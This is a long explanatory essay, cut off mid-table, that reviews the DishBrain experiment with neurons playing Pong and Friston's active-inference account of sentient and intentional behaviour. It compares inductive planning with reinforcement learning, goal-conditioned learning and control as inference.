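Living neurons change their own connections without a training program, and an experimenter may control only the signals they receive. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether feedback alone, without a reward, can organise a network towards a goal. If it can do so with cells in a dish, the same reasoning might apply to artificial networks.

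In DishBrain, the experiment most often cited for it, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cultured brain cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They report in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that the cells improved within minutes. Brett Kagan works for Cortical Labs, an Australian company, and Friston is a co-author. The 2021 preprint by Kagan and colleagues discloses that two of them worked for the company and had an interest in related patents.

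### How the cells played

The researchers took cortical neurons from mouse embryos or made them from human stem cells, and grew roughly a million cells on each chip. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Which electrode pulsed showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer.

Other electrodes recorded the cells' activity in fixed "motor regions". More activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Few cultures were evenly active, so the software rescaled the activity to keep the paddle from drifting to one side.

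The cells also received feedback:

- After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and play continued.
- After a miss, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a pause of another four seconds, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The researchers derived this scheme from the free energy principle. If neurons act to reduce surprise, they should learn to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable signals. An experimenter could then train them by making the results of a miss unpredictable, without supplying anything like food or dopamine.

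### Did the cultures improve?

The main comparison covers 399 sessions. The researchers measured rally length (the number of hits before a miss) and compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15.

| Group | Sessions | What moved the paddle | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Resting neurons | 42 | 20 cultures that received no signals | No |
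| Chips without cells | 80 | Electrical noise | No |
| Computer simulation | 38 | Random numbers | No |

In the last 15 minutes, both groups of playing neurons had longer rallies than every control group. The randomly driven paddle moved more than the neurons' paddle but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement alone doesn't explain the improvement. Another control, using electrically inactive kidney cells, also showed no learning.

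The improvement from early to late play has a t value of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of sessions gives standardised effects of about 0.6 and 0.9, meaning the average improvement was 0.6 or 0.9 times the standard deviation of the improvement across sessions. The improvement was fairly consistent, but that doesn't mean the cells played well. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* that an average culture got through about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. Each miss was followed by eight seconds of stimulation and pause, so the culture would have spent about nine of those minutes waiting for the next serve.

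The evidence is also weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because each culture played many sessions and sessions with the same culture are not independent. The human cultures started out worse than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the random paddle, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Their lead over the controls late in the session is better evidence of learning than that improvement.

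Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

### What happened without feedback

In a second experiment of 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual feedback. For others, the researchers replaced the random stimulation after a miss with silence and removed the pulse after a hit, but still restarted the ball in a random direction. In a third condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. These cultures received signals about the ball's position, but none that marked a hit or a miss.

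The researchers measured each culture's performance relative to its own activity at rest. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. In the last 15 minutes, these cultures performed best, followed by those that received silence and then those without feedback.

This is the best evidence that the consequences of hits and misses mattered. But the conditions also differed in how much stimulation the cells received and in how the ball moved after a miss. A stronger control would give cultures the same bursts of random stimulation at times unrelated to their misses. If those cultures improved just as much, the stimulation itself would explain the improvement, rather than its connection to what the cells did. Kagan and colleagues leave tests of stimulation unconnected to the game for future work, and call their conclusions about feedback tentative.

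### Does free energy explain the learning?

To test their explanation, the researchers used the entropy of the cells' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As they predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random stimulation that followed a miss.

However, this entropy measures how unpredictable the cells' firing is, not how improbable their input is under a model. For each short time window, the researchers calculated

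H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a spike. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, H rises from 0.47 to 0.88. Stimulation that simply makes quiet cells fire more often will therefore increase entropy. The researchers also divided entropy by the number of spikes, and the increase after random stimulation remained. But this correction has the opposite bias: the score is 4.7 when p is 0.1 and only 2.9 when p is 0.3, so it can rise just because the cells become quieter.

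That may help to explain the awkward result that, after a miss, the corrected entropy was higher in the cultures that received silence than in those that received random stimulation, even though the cultures that received silence learned less. Kagan and colleagues respond that the entropy of the cells' activity need not match the entropy of their input. They argue that silence still made a miss less predictable than a hit, because the ball restarted in a random direction. This is plausible, but it means that we cannot use the entropy measurements to judge how surprising the input was to the cells.

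The comparison between play and rest also doesn't show that entropy fell as the cultures improved. Kagan and colleagues call their findings supportive but not conclusive, and say that future work should include a generative model. Friston says a claim needs such a model to be testable. He and his colleagues later simulated the experiment with an explicit model, but a simulation can't establish that the living cells used one.

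### Learning by avoiding stimulation

Simpler explanations already existed for learning in cultured neurons. In 2001, Shahaf and Marom stimulated cultures of rat neurons until a chosen group of cells responded in the desired way, then stopped. After repeated cycles, the response came faster and more reliably. Marom explained this by the stimulus regulation principle, according to which stimulation keeps changing a network's connections and removing it leaves the current ones in place.

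Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2016), in *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance*, ask why the network would then need several cycles, and why each new round of stimulation wouldn't destroy what it had learned. They propose that the timing of stimulation matters instead. Their explanation relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that biologists have found in many species. Under this rule, the connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first fires within about 20 milliseconds before the second, and weaker if it fires shortly after.

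Suppose an experimenter stimulates an input neuron, and an output neuron then fires. If this stops the stimulation, the input neuron fires just before the output neuron but not just after it. The connection strengthens, and the output neuron becomes more likely to respond next time. If the output neuron's firing instead starts the stimulation, the input neuron fires second and the connection weakens. Activity that ends stimulation therefore becomes more likely, without the network calculating a prediction error or representing an outcome.

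Sinapayen and colleagues tested this in simulated networks of 100 spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. Of 20 networks, 18 learned to produce a desired pattern of activity when doing so ended the stimulation. None learned without stimulation.

They also connected networks to a simulated robot that received stimulation when it approached a wall. By the end, these robots spent 43% of their time near walls, compared with 64% for robots that received constant stimulation. In another test, robots that received the same average amount of stimulation as the learners, but regardless of their position, spent more than 80% of their time near walls. This last test is close to the control missing from DishBrain. The results show that a simple local rule can produce behaviour that looks purposeful and depends on feedback.

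The rule is harder to apply to DishBrain. A hit also brought stimulation (ten pulses on each of eight electrodes), so cells that avoided all stimulation might have avoided hits too. In the silent condition, a miss ended the stimulation for several seconds. If that strengthened the activity before it, the cultures should have learned to miss. Yet they did better than cultures without feedback, although they did not improve significantly. The rule also covers only 20 milliseconds, and the paddle movement responsible for a miss could come much earlier than that.

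Avoidance and prediction may overlap. In *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), simulated networks with the same kind of plasticity learned to predict sequences of input. The paper treats prediction as one way to avoid the effects of stimulation, alongside acting to stop it and ignoring it. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) goes further, describing stimulus avoidance as an intrinsic motivation that emerges from the rules of individual neurons. On this account, a network could have a motive without representing what it seeks in its activity.

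Kagan and colleagues also suggest that the brief, regular pulses after a hit may stabilise the connections that produced it, while the random stimulation after a miss may disrupt the current ones. A culture would then keep connections that happened to work and lose those that didn't. They present this as a way cells might minimise free energy, but it could equally be trial and error without any model of the ball. This mechanism would explain why cultures given silence didn't improve significantly, since silence neither stabilises nor disrupts connections, but not why they outperformed cultures without feedback.

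An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by following every miss with the same four-second pattern of strong pulses. If the cells minimise free energy, they could learn to predict the pattern and would then have less reason to avoid it, but if they simply avoid strong or prolonged stimulation, they should still learn to hit the ball. In DishBrain, the stimulation after a miss was less predictable than the pulse after a hit, but it was also stronger and 40 times as long, so the results cannot show which difference mattered.

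Even a material without neurons can improve at Pong. Strong (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-based gel to a simulated game. The gel improved as it acquired a kind of memory, becoming about 10% better at hitting the ball, according to Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice*. An electric field moves charged particles through the gel, and Physics World's *Electro active material learns to play pong* explains that each successive stimulation moves them less as they gather. Their position therefore depends on past stimulation. Improvement with practice is thus poor evidence by itself for inference or intention. The differences between DishBrain's feedback conditions are more informative, because they suggest that the cells responded to the consequences of their activity.

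The data support a modest, feedback-dependent improvement within a session. They do not show that the cells predicted the ball's path or represented hitting it as a goal. The software defined a hit and determined what followed it, and Kagan and colleagues describe the goal as "externally defined".

### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the paper's title provoked more argument than its data did. Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not require felt experience. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids the word because other writers use it to mean consciousness, or experiences that feel good or bad.

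Thirty researchers signed a letter to the journal *Neuron*, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defend the negative reaction among scientists as legitimate and challenge the claim that the neurons displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. When the Pong paper appeared, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the work but described the results as simple circuit responses rather than science-fiction intelligence (Science Media Centre, 2022).

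In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues deny that they intended to oversell the results. They say they meant "sentience" to be a modest technical term, like "surprise" or "belief" in the same literature. They also note that researchers have identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their own usage fits many of them. They agree that papers should include glossaries and that the field needs standard definitions.

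They also concede that their introduction left out some earlier work the critics had identified. Researchers had connected cultured neurons to simulated worlds before DishBrain. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes cultures that controlled a simulated animal and others that learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable.

A technical definition prevents one misunderstanding but makes the claim much less remarkable. The simulated networks of Sinapayen and colleagues also respond to input through adaptive internal processes, so they would count as sentient in this sense. Kagan and colleagues add the more demanding requirement that a sentient system infer how its actions will affect its surroundings, but there is little evidence that the cells do this. In a video caption, Kagan and colleagues remark that after a hit the paddle often moves to where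 the ball will return, before the ball has reached the far wall. Showing that the cells anticipated the ball would require a systematic comparison with chance.

In *Playing Brains*, the ethicists Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) think that DishBrain may not be conscious but that future versions could be. They accept the DishBrain researchers' free energy framework for the sake of argument and combine it with a theory of consciousness based on the same principle. They therefore warn that training cells with unpredictable stimulation might one day cause suffering, and they recommend caution.

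### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and later work

Khajehnejad and colleagues, including Kagan, compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained each algorithm 150 times, each time from a new random start and for 70 rallies, about as many as a culture played in a session. In the last 15 minutes, or the equivalent for an algorithm, the cultures had longer rallies than the algorithms. Only the cultures' rallies grew significantly longer over the session.

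The algorithms received one of three kinds of input, and two of these put them at a disadvantage:

- In one version, an algorithm received an image of the changes between successive frames of the game.
- In another, it received only the changes in the ball's and paddle's coordinates, which do not reveal where either is.
- In the third, it received the ball's position in the arena but not the paddle's, whereas the cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle.

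The comparison based on images is therefore the most useful. There, the cultures did better after 70 rallies, but all three algorithms overtook them when training continued for tens of thousands. An algorithm that starts with random weights also has to learn to find the ball in the images, while the cultures received the ball's position directly. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that faster-learning algorithms exist and suggest testing them. The results show that the cultures could improve with little practice, but not that living neurons learn faster than artificial networks in general.

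The same study found that correlations between recording sites changed over a session of play but not over a period of rest. The resting cells received no stimulation, so the difference could be due to learning or to the stimulation itself.

None of this is an independent replication, because the comparison uses the company's own system and data. *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, a 2026 study of what distinguishes successful from unsuccessful learning in DishBrain, reports the same numbers of cultures and sessions, so it appears to analyse the same recordings. According to *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, a 2026 review, brain organoids (small three-dimensional clusters of brain tissue) with closed-loop feedback have learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. This supports the wider claim that feedback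 can train living networks, but it does not test whether the Pong result can be replicated, because the task and tissue are different.

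## When does Friston call behaviour intentional?

DishBrain's cultures got better at a game whose goal people had defined. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues simulate the experiment on a computer and ask what a system would need to act on an intention. They released the paper as a preprint in December 2023, and *Neural Computation* published it in 2025. Kagan is one of the 13 authors, and seven others list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference.

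### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Behaviour is reactive if the present situation determines the action directly, without a prediction of its outcome. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room is too cold. They also class model-free reinforcement learning as reactive, because a lookup table or a neural network selects the action for each situation without an explicit model of the world.

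In the preprint, Friston and colleagues call behaviour sentient if the agent chooses its actions by predicting their sensory consequences. They call it intentional if, in addition, an end state represented in the agent's model limits what the agent may do next. Purely as illustrations, they suggest that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be both. Neither term, as they use it, requires felt experience.

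Each of the last two kinds has its own rule for choosing a policy. Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, write out the second one for a later model:

sentient: probability of π ∝ exp( −γ G(π) )

intentional: probability of π ∝ exp( −γ [ G(π) + H(π) ] )

G is the expected free energy, as before. H is the inductive cost (not an entropy here), which penalises moves that bring the agent no closer to its intended state.

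These definitions differ from everyday usage. Most people would say that the rat that checks the cue and then fetches the food meant to get the food, but it would count as merely sentient, because it has a preference about what it will observe and no intended end state. A thermostat's set temperature has the two marks of a desire, since evidence does not revise it and it controls what the thermostat does. Yet the thermostat counts as reactive, because it predicts nothing. The classification therefore depends on how a system plans as well as whether it has a target.

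### Planning backwards

Friston and colleagues calculate H by inductive planning, which adapts a standard technique called backward induction. Suppose an agent is in the hall of a house and intends to be in the garden. The hall leads to the kitchen and to a balcony overlooking the garden. The kitchen leads to the cellar, and the cellar leads to the garden. The agent can go through each door in both directions or stay where it is. It then plans as follows:

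1. It starts a list that contains only the intended state, the garden.
2. It adds every room from which one move leads to a room on the list. The first round adds the cellar, the second the kitchen and the third the hall.
3. It stops when its present position appears. The hall appears in the third round, so the garden is three moves away.
4. It goes back to the list from the round before, which contained the garden, the cellar and the kitchen. To stay on a shortest route, it must be in one of these rooms after its next move. The hall and the balcony are ineligible.
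5. It adds a high cost, H, to any policy that leads to an ineligible room, and chooses by the second rule above.

After each move, the agent repeats the calculation from its new position.

To see how H and G interact, suppose the agent also has a prior preference of 0.7 for seeing greenery and 0.1 each for seeing the hall, the kitchen and the cellar. It knows the house perfectly, so it has nothing to learn, and G depends only on these preferences. The penalty for an ineligible room is ln 1,000, or 6.91, and γ is 1.

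| Next move | G | Probability from G alone | H | Probability from G and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the balcony | 0.36 | 0.78 | 6.91 | 0.007 |
| Go to the kitchen | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Stay in the hall | 2.30 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

An agent that looks one move ahead and uses only G will probably go to the balcony, where it can see greenery, and then probably stay there. The agent with an intended state will almost certainly go to the kitchen, although it prefers seeing the garden to seeing the kitchen. If two moves were eligible, the agent would use G to choose between them, so it could still take the more pleasant or more informative of two equally short routes.

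The method is fast because each entry on the list is a yes or no. In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, it plans 64 moves ahead within milliseconds. But the list doesn't record how likely each move is to succeed. A transition counts as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025), a later application, confirms that the method treats predictable and unpredictable environments identically when it checks which states it can reach.

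This can produce bad plans. Suppose there is a rickety ladder from the balcony to the garden, and the agent manages to climb down it once in 20 attempts. If the threshold is below 0.05, the balcony joins the list in the first round and the hall in the second. The kitchen becomes ineligible, and the agent goes to the balcony to try the ladder. It will need 21 moves on average, although the route through the kitchen takes three.

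Friston and colleagues acknowledge that inductive planning suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of how states follow one another. They defend this restriction by arguing that nobody can intend an outcome without specifying it fairly precisely, and that learning tends to make an agent's model more precise. But the first argument supports only the need for precise goals, and people often intend an outcome without knowing whether their actions will bring it about. Someone running for a train may intend to catch it even if the chance is slight. So it is not obvious that intention requires precise knowledge of how states follow one another, even though inductive planning does.

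### Learning Pong by avoiding noise

In the easy version of the simulated Pong game, a ball bounced diagonally around a grid of 5 × 6 pixels. At each step, the agent could move a one-pixel-wide paddle left or right, or leave it still. Whenever the agent missed the ball, every pixel received random input, much like the stimulation that followed a miss in DishBrain.

The agent had a generative model with 40 hidden states that followed one another in a loop, and a second set of states for the paddle. The model did not initially specify what any state looked like, or that the agent controlled a paddle. The agent learned by counting which pixels were on in each state.

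After a while, the agent learned that some states, the misses, led to unpredictable pixels. The ambiguity term in G penalises these states. If each of the 30 pixels is equally likely to be on or off, the ambiguity is 30 × ln 2 = 20.8. At a precision of 1, an agent that has fully learned this is about a billion times less likely to choose a move that leads to a miss than an otherwise equally attractive move with a predictable result.

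The agent missed every ball for the first 150 steps. By the end of the 512-step run, about two minutes of simulated time, it had managed rallies of up to seven hits. It had no preference for hitting the ball, and if the researchers had put the noise after hits instead of misses, it would have learned to miss by the same rule.

In the hard version, the grid was 8 pixels wide and 4 high, so the ball came back sooner and the paddle had further to go. The agent took about twice as long to learn, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. It looked only one step ahead, and by the time a miss was imminent, it was often too late to reach the ball.

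Friston and colleagues then gave the agent intended states, those in which the paddle hits the ball. After about a minute, this agent managed rallies of four to six, and after about three minutes it played fluently.

This comparison is hard to interpret. The hard-game run without intended states lasted about two minutes, whereas the agent with intended states became fluent in the two minutes after that. The paper also reports only one run of each. More importantly, the agent with intended states could plan much further ahead, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having a goal from the effect of foresight. A better control would be an agent that has no intended states but plans far enough ahead to predict a noisy miss. If it also played fluently, skill at hard Pong would not be evidence of an intention.

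### What the simulations imply about the cultures

The living cultures produced short rallies, like the simulated agent without intended states, but never the sustained play of the agent that had them. Friston and colleagues therefore suggest that the cultures' behaviour may have been sentient but not intentional.

Both halves of this judgement are open to doubt. A beginner at tennis intends to return the ball but usually fails, so poor play does not rule out an intention. The simulated agent with intended states also had to learn before it could play well. The cultures' behaviour may have been merely reactive, because the DishBrain experiment did not rule out that the cells were avoiding strong stimulation.

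The published abstract is more cautious than the preprint's. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that neuronal networks learn structured behaviours "in the absence of reward or reinforcement". In the journal, they dropped the claim that reward was absent and wrote that the networks "reorganize activity" to demonstrate these behaviours "when embodied in structured information landscapes". They also weakened their claim about learning, from cultures that "spontaneously learn to play Pong" to cultures that "modulated activity to improve gameplay in a simplified version of Pong". The preprint's abstract described sentient behaviour as an emergent property of neuronal networks, but in the journal they wrote only that "key definitions" of it "may arise" as such a property.

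### A maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The second simulation shows how an intended state and a preference can work together. An agent in a maze could see only whether its own square was white or black. It preferred white, and Friston and colleagues compare landing on black to a foot shock. At first the agent did not know which squares were black, so the information term in G led it to visit every square before returning to any.

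The researchers then gave the agent a target square as its intended state. With a mild preference for white squares (odds of about 2.7 to 1), it took a short cut across a black square. With a strong preference (about 55 to 1), it took a route of about 20 steps that stayed on white squares, because the preference removed all moves onto black squares before the agent began planning backwards. The intended state therefore set the destination, and the preference restricted the route. If every route crossed a black square, then under the strong preference the backward list would never reach the agent's position, and H could not guide it.

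The third simulation used a version of the Tower of Hanoi with four coloured balls on three towers. The agent had to turn one arrangement into another by moving one ball at a time. It had already learned what each of the 360 arrangements looked like and which moves were possible. Friston and colleagues set 100 problems and allowed 12 moves for each.

One agent had a mild preference for the look of the target arrangement. It solved problems that needed up to four moves and failed all that needed five or more. The other agent had the target as its intended state and solved all 100 problems. Both evaluated only their next move, but the second used H to identify which moves were on a shortest route.

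Friston and colleagues attribute the difference to defining the goal as a hidden state instead of an outcome. But every arrangement in this puzzle looks different, so preferring the target's appearance should amount to preferring the target itself. Two other differences explain the failures better. The first agent had a separate preference for each of 12 locations, so it favoured arrangements that partly resembled the target, and it looked only one move ahead. Like the agent on the balcony, it therefore got stuck whenever it had to move a ball out of place to make progress. The second agent in effect searched the whole puzzle backwards from the solution. Any standard shortest-path method would also have solved all 100 problems.

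An experiment with a real robot arm supports this explanation, because it held the type of goal fixed and changed only the planning. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes neural networks trained without rewards on about 130 hours of robot recordings to predict how a scene will change after each action. To set a task, the researchers supplied a picture of the desired result, which the network encoded as a hidden state. A planner then searched for actions whose predicted result was close to that state.

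With a single level of planning, the arm never picked up a cup and put it in the right place. The task required movements that at first took the scene further from the goal picture, and the planner did not choose them. The researchers then added a second network that predicted over longer periods and supplied intermediate states as targets for the first. With this addition, the arm succeeded in 70% of 50 attempts with a cup and 60% of 50 with a box. Its success rate at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. Both versions had the same goal, represented in the same way, so the improvement came from better planning.

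### Where the intentions came from

The agents in these simulations did not form their own intentions. Friston and colleagues specified the intended outcomes (the hits, the target square and the target arrangement), and they compare this to telling a child what is expected of her. They also supplied part of each agent's knowledge. In Pong, for instance, the agent learned what each state looked like, but the researchers had already specified how the states followed one another.

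In a reader's comment on *AI and Agency*, a Brains page presenting an interview with Friston, Wolfgang Stegemann raises the familiar objection about where goals come from against Friston's whole framework. The objection doesn't count against the simulations' narrower result about what an agent can do with an intended state once it has one.

Later models fill in some of what was missing. The agent in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* learned an arcade game with a ball, a paddle, falling bombs and targets, without knowing at the start how one state of the game led to another. It first watched 10,000 frames of random play to find out which parts of the game depended on one another. It then learned from about 170 short games that included a reward, keeping only the transitions that led to or from a rewarded state and avoided losses. After that, it chose its own moves by inductive planning and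 won the maximum of 11 rewards without a loss in each of 50 games. It needed only about 1,000 of the game's 258,552 possible transitions to do this.

This agent treated a state as a goal if that state produced a reward, without being given a list of intended states. But its designers decided what to reward. *From pixels to planning* (2024) likewise switches on inductive planning by "specifying events that entail a reward".

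Van de Maele and colleagues add a higher level that chooses the intended state. Their simulated animal had to visit four places in a fixed order to collect rewards, then start again. The places changed between blocks of trials, but their order did not. The higher level learned the order from the rewards and passed the next place to the lower level, which planned a route. The lower level kept this intended state until the animal reached the place or found a reward. The animal could form a new intention by itself whenever it completed the previous one, although rewards still determined which places were worth visiting.

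The model also lets researchers compare inductive planning with a mammal's brain, and it reproduces several patterns of activity recorded in the frontal cortex of rodents doing this task. However, its higher level has states that represent the same abstract goal regardless of location, and no such neurons appeared in the recordings. Van de Maele and colleagues note that other researchers have reported such neurons in rhesus monkeys. They describe their own comparison as qualitative, so it leaves open whether rodents plan this way.

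### Can reinforcement learning produce the same behaviour?

In the preprint, Friston and colleagues say they have shown that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. Their simulations cannot establish this, because they compare active inference agents only with one another and include no reinforcement learning agent.

The claim also conflicts with Friston and colleagues' own definitions. They describe reactive behaviour in terms of model-free reinforcement learning, but some reinforcement learning is model-based. MuZero, for example, uses a learned model to compare the consequences of possible moves before it chooses one. They acknowledge that model-based agents simulate possible futures, so such agents should count as sentient, at least if they predict what they will observe. *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum,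 similarly objects to calling even very advanced reinforcement learning "reactive" while calling quite simple active inference agents "sentient". It advises readers to ignore the labels and look at what each system does.

Friston and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning defines a goal by a reward, whereas an intentional agent's goal is a state. But in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the goal is also a state, which the designer specifies. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the desired result, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and no rewards. A network learned to estimate how likely each action was to lead to each later state, and the arm chose actions that made the goal state more likely. The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and finally to pick it up. It first succeeded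 after an average of 9,329 attempts, while an arm that moved at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) reports that much deeper networks, with up to 1,024 layers, improved performance in this kind of task by a factor of 2 to 50.

Liu and colleagues also point out that, when states are discrete, aiming for a goal state in this way is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The house example shows why the choice of description makes little difference. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the garden, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

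| Room | Moves from the garden | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0 | 10 |
| Cellar | 1 | 9 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 8.1 |
| Hall | 3 | 7.29 |
| Balcony | 4 | 6.56 |

An agent that always moves to the most valuable room it can reach will go from the hall to the kitchen, then the cellar, then the garden, as the inductive planner does. It also handles the ladder better than the planner, because its values include the chance of failure. Trying the ladder repeatedly has a value of only 3.1, so the agent still goes through the kitchen.

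Inductive planning has practical advantages over the other method, because it needs only yes-or-no calculations and G still leads the agent to explore. But these advantages do not make one agent intentional and the other not. Friston and colleagues say their Pong agent optimises "no reward or cost", yet it avoids ineligible states because H assigns them a high cost.

### Could an unexplainable network have intentions?

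Friston and colleagues also write in the preprint that a baby or an "unexplainable neural network" could not, by definition, act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states or any mechanism to specify intended states.

This depends on what "unexplainable" means. If it means that the network contains no such model, the claim is true by definition, but we still don't know which networks it applies to. If it means that people don't understand the network, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the network may contain a model that nobody has found yet.

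Something similar has happened with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the network, which other researchers had designed for model-free reinforcement learning. It had no explicit model of the puzzle, so it belonged in the reactive category, but they found plans in its activity. They could tell from this activity where the network would later move and which way it would push each box. The network extended some planned routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. By changing the activity, Bush and colleagues could make the network adopt and carry out a different plan.

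The network chooses actions by predicting their effects, so its behaviour is not merely reactive. We therefore cannot tell from a training method which of the three kinds of behaviour it will produce. It is less clear whether the network's behaviour is also intentional. Like an inductive planner, the network works partly backwards from where the boxes should end up. But the targets are visible on the board, so the network may read them from its input each time and not need to store an end state of its own.

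If researchers found activity that both represented an end state and ruled out moves that could not lead there, the network would already have met the main conditions of Friston and colleagues' definition before they looked, even though nobody had designed it to.

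## What do neural-network agents gain from active inference over reinforcement learning?

The Sokoban network learned to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning. Other researchers have built neural networks to follow the equations of active inference. They hoped these agents would explore better than reinforcement learning agents, and some now argue that active inference agents would also be safer.

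### Replacing tables with networks

The rat in the maze can store its generative model as tables of probabilities, with an entry for each combination of state and observation. An agent that sees through a camera cannot do this. Even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. A deep active inference agent therefore uses neural networks to calculate the probabilities:

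- A likelihood network predicts the observation from the hidden state. Another network works in the opposite direction and turns each observation into a belief about the hidden state.
- A transition network predicts the next hidden state from the present one and an action.
- An action network gives each action a probability, so the agent does not have to compare every possible plan.

A training program records what the agent does and observes, then uses backpropagation to lower the networks' variational free energy on these records. The networks learn to predict each observation while keeping the agent's beliefs close to the transition network's predictions. To choose an action, the agent uses the transition network to simulate possible futures and scores them by expected free energy. The action network can then learn to imitate these choices.

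The designer usually writes the prior preference as a formula outside the networks. Changing the formula changes the planner's choices immediately, but the action network's recommendations stay the same until it is trained further.

In 2018, Kai Ueltzhöffer trained an early agent of this kind to drive a simulated car up a hill so steep that the car first had to roll backwards to gather speed. In 2020, Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues added a tree search over possible futures. The same year, Alexander Tschantz and colleagues trained several transition networks and used the differences between their predictions to estimate how much the agent could learn from an action.

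Model-based reinforcement learning agents contain much the same networks. Any advantage of active inference must therefore come mainly from how it scores the futures.

### Control as inference

Researchers can also express reinforcement learning as inference. This approach, called control as inference, adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the reward, shifted so that it is never above 0. The agent assumes the answer is "yes" and infers which action it probably took.

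Suppose one action earns a reward of 0 and another earns −1.386, so their probabilities of being optimal are 1 and 0.25. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An active inference agent that assigns preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 to the actions' results, with a precision of 1, chooses the actions with the same probabilities.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, derived both methods and concluded that they differ mainly in where the goal enters the model. Control as inference keeps the model of the world unbiased and adds the goal as a separate variable, whereas active inference builds the goal into the prior over observations. Putting the goal into the likelihood instead gives a version of active inference that exactly matches control as inference in a fully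 observed world.

Other differences between active inference and control as inference are easier to remove. Active inference usually evaluates sequences of actions in a partly hidden world, while control as inference usually evaluates single actions in a fully visible one. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), explains that either method can be rewritten in the other's form. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control.

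Where the model encodes the goal still affects exploration. Suppose the rat can look at a working cue or at a blank wall, and it likes each cue signal exactly as much as the sight of the wall. With one-step planning, control as inference gives both options the same score, while active inference gives the cue a higher score because its objective includes an information term.

A reward maximiser that plans two steps ahead would also visit the cue, because learning where the food is improves its next choice. The information term is most useful when the agent can't plan far enough ahead to include the later benefit of the information, or hasn't yet learned that a reward exists. Reinforcement learning agents can get the same benefit from a bonus that engineers add by hand.

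### Maximising a preference or matching it

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces the information term to a choice between two objectives. An agent with an evidence objective tries to make preferred outcomes as probable as possible, while one with a divergence objective tries to match the whole distribution of outcomes to the preferred distribution.

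Suppose an agent has full control over which of two outcomes occurs, and its preferences are 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If it produces the first outcome a fraction m of the time, the two objectives are

evidence (to maximise) = m ln 0.8 + (1 − m) ln 0.2

divergence (to minimise) = m ln( m / 0.8 ) + (1 − m) ln( (1 − m) / 0.2 )

| How often the first outcome occurs | Evidence | Divergence |
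|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.916 | 0.223 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.223 | 0.223 |

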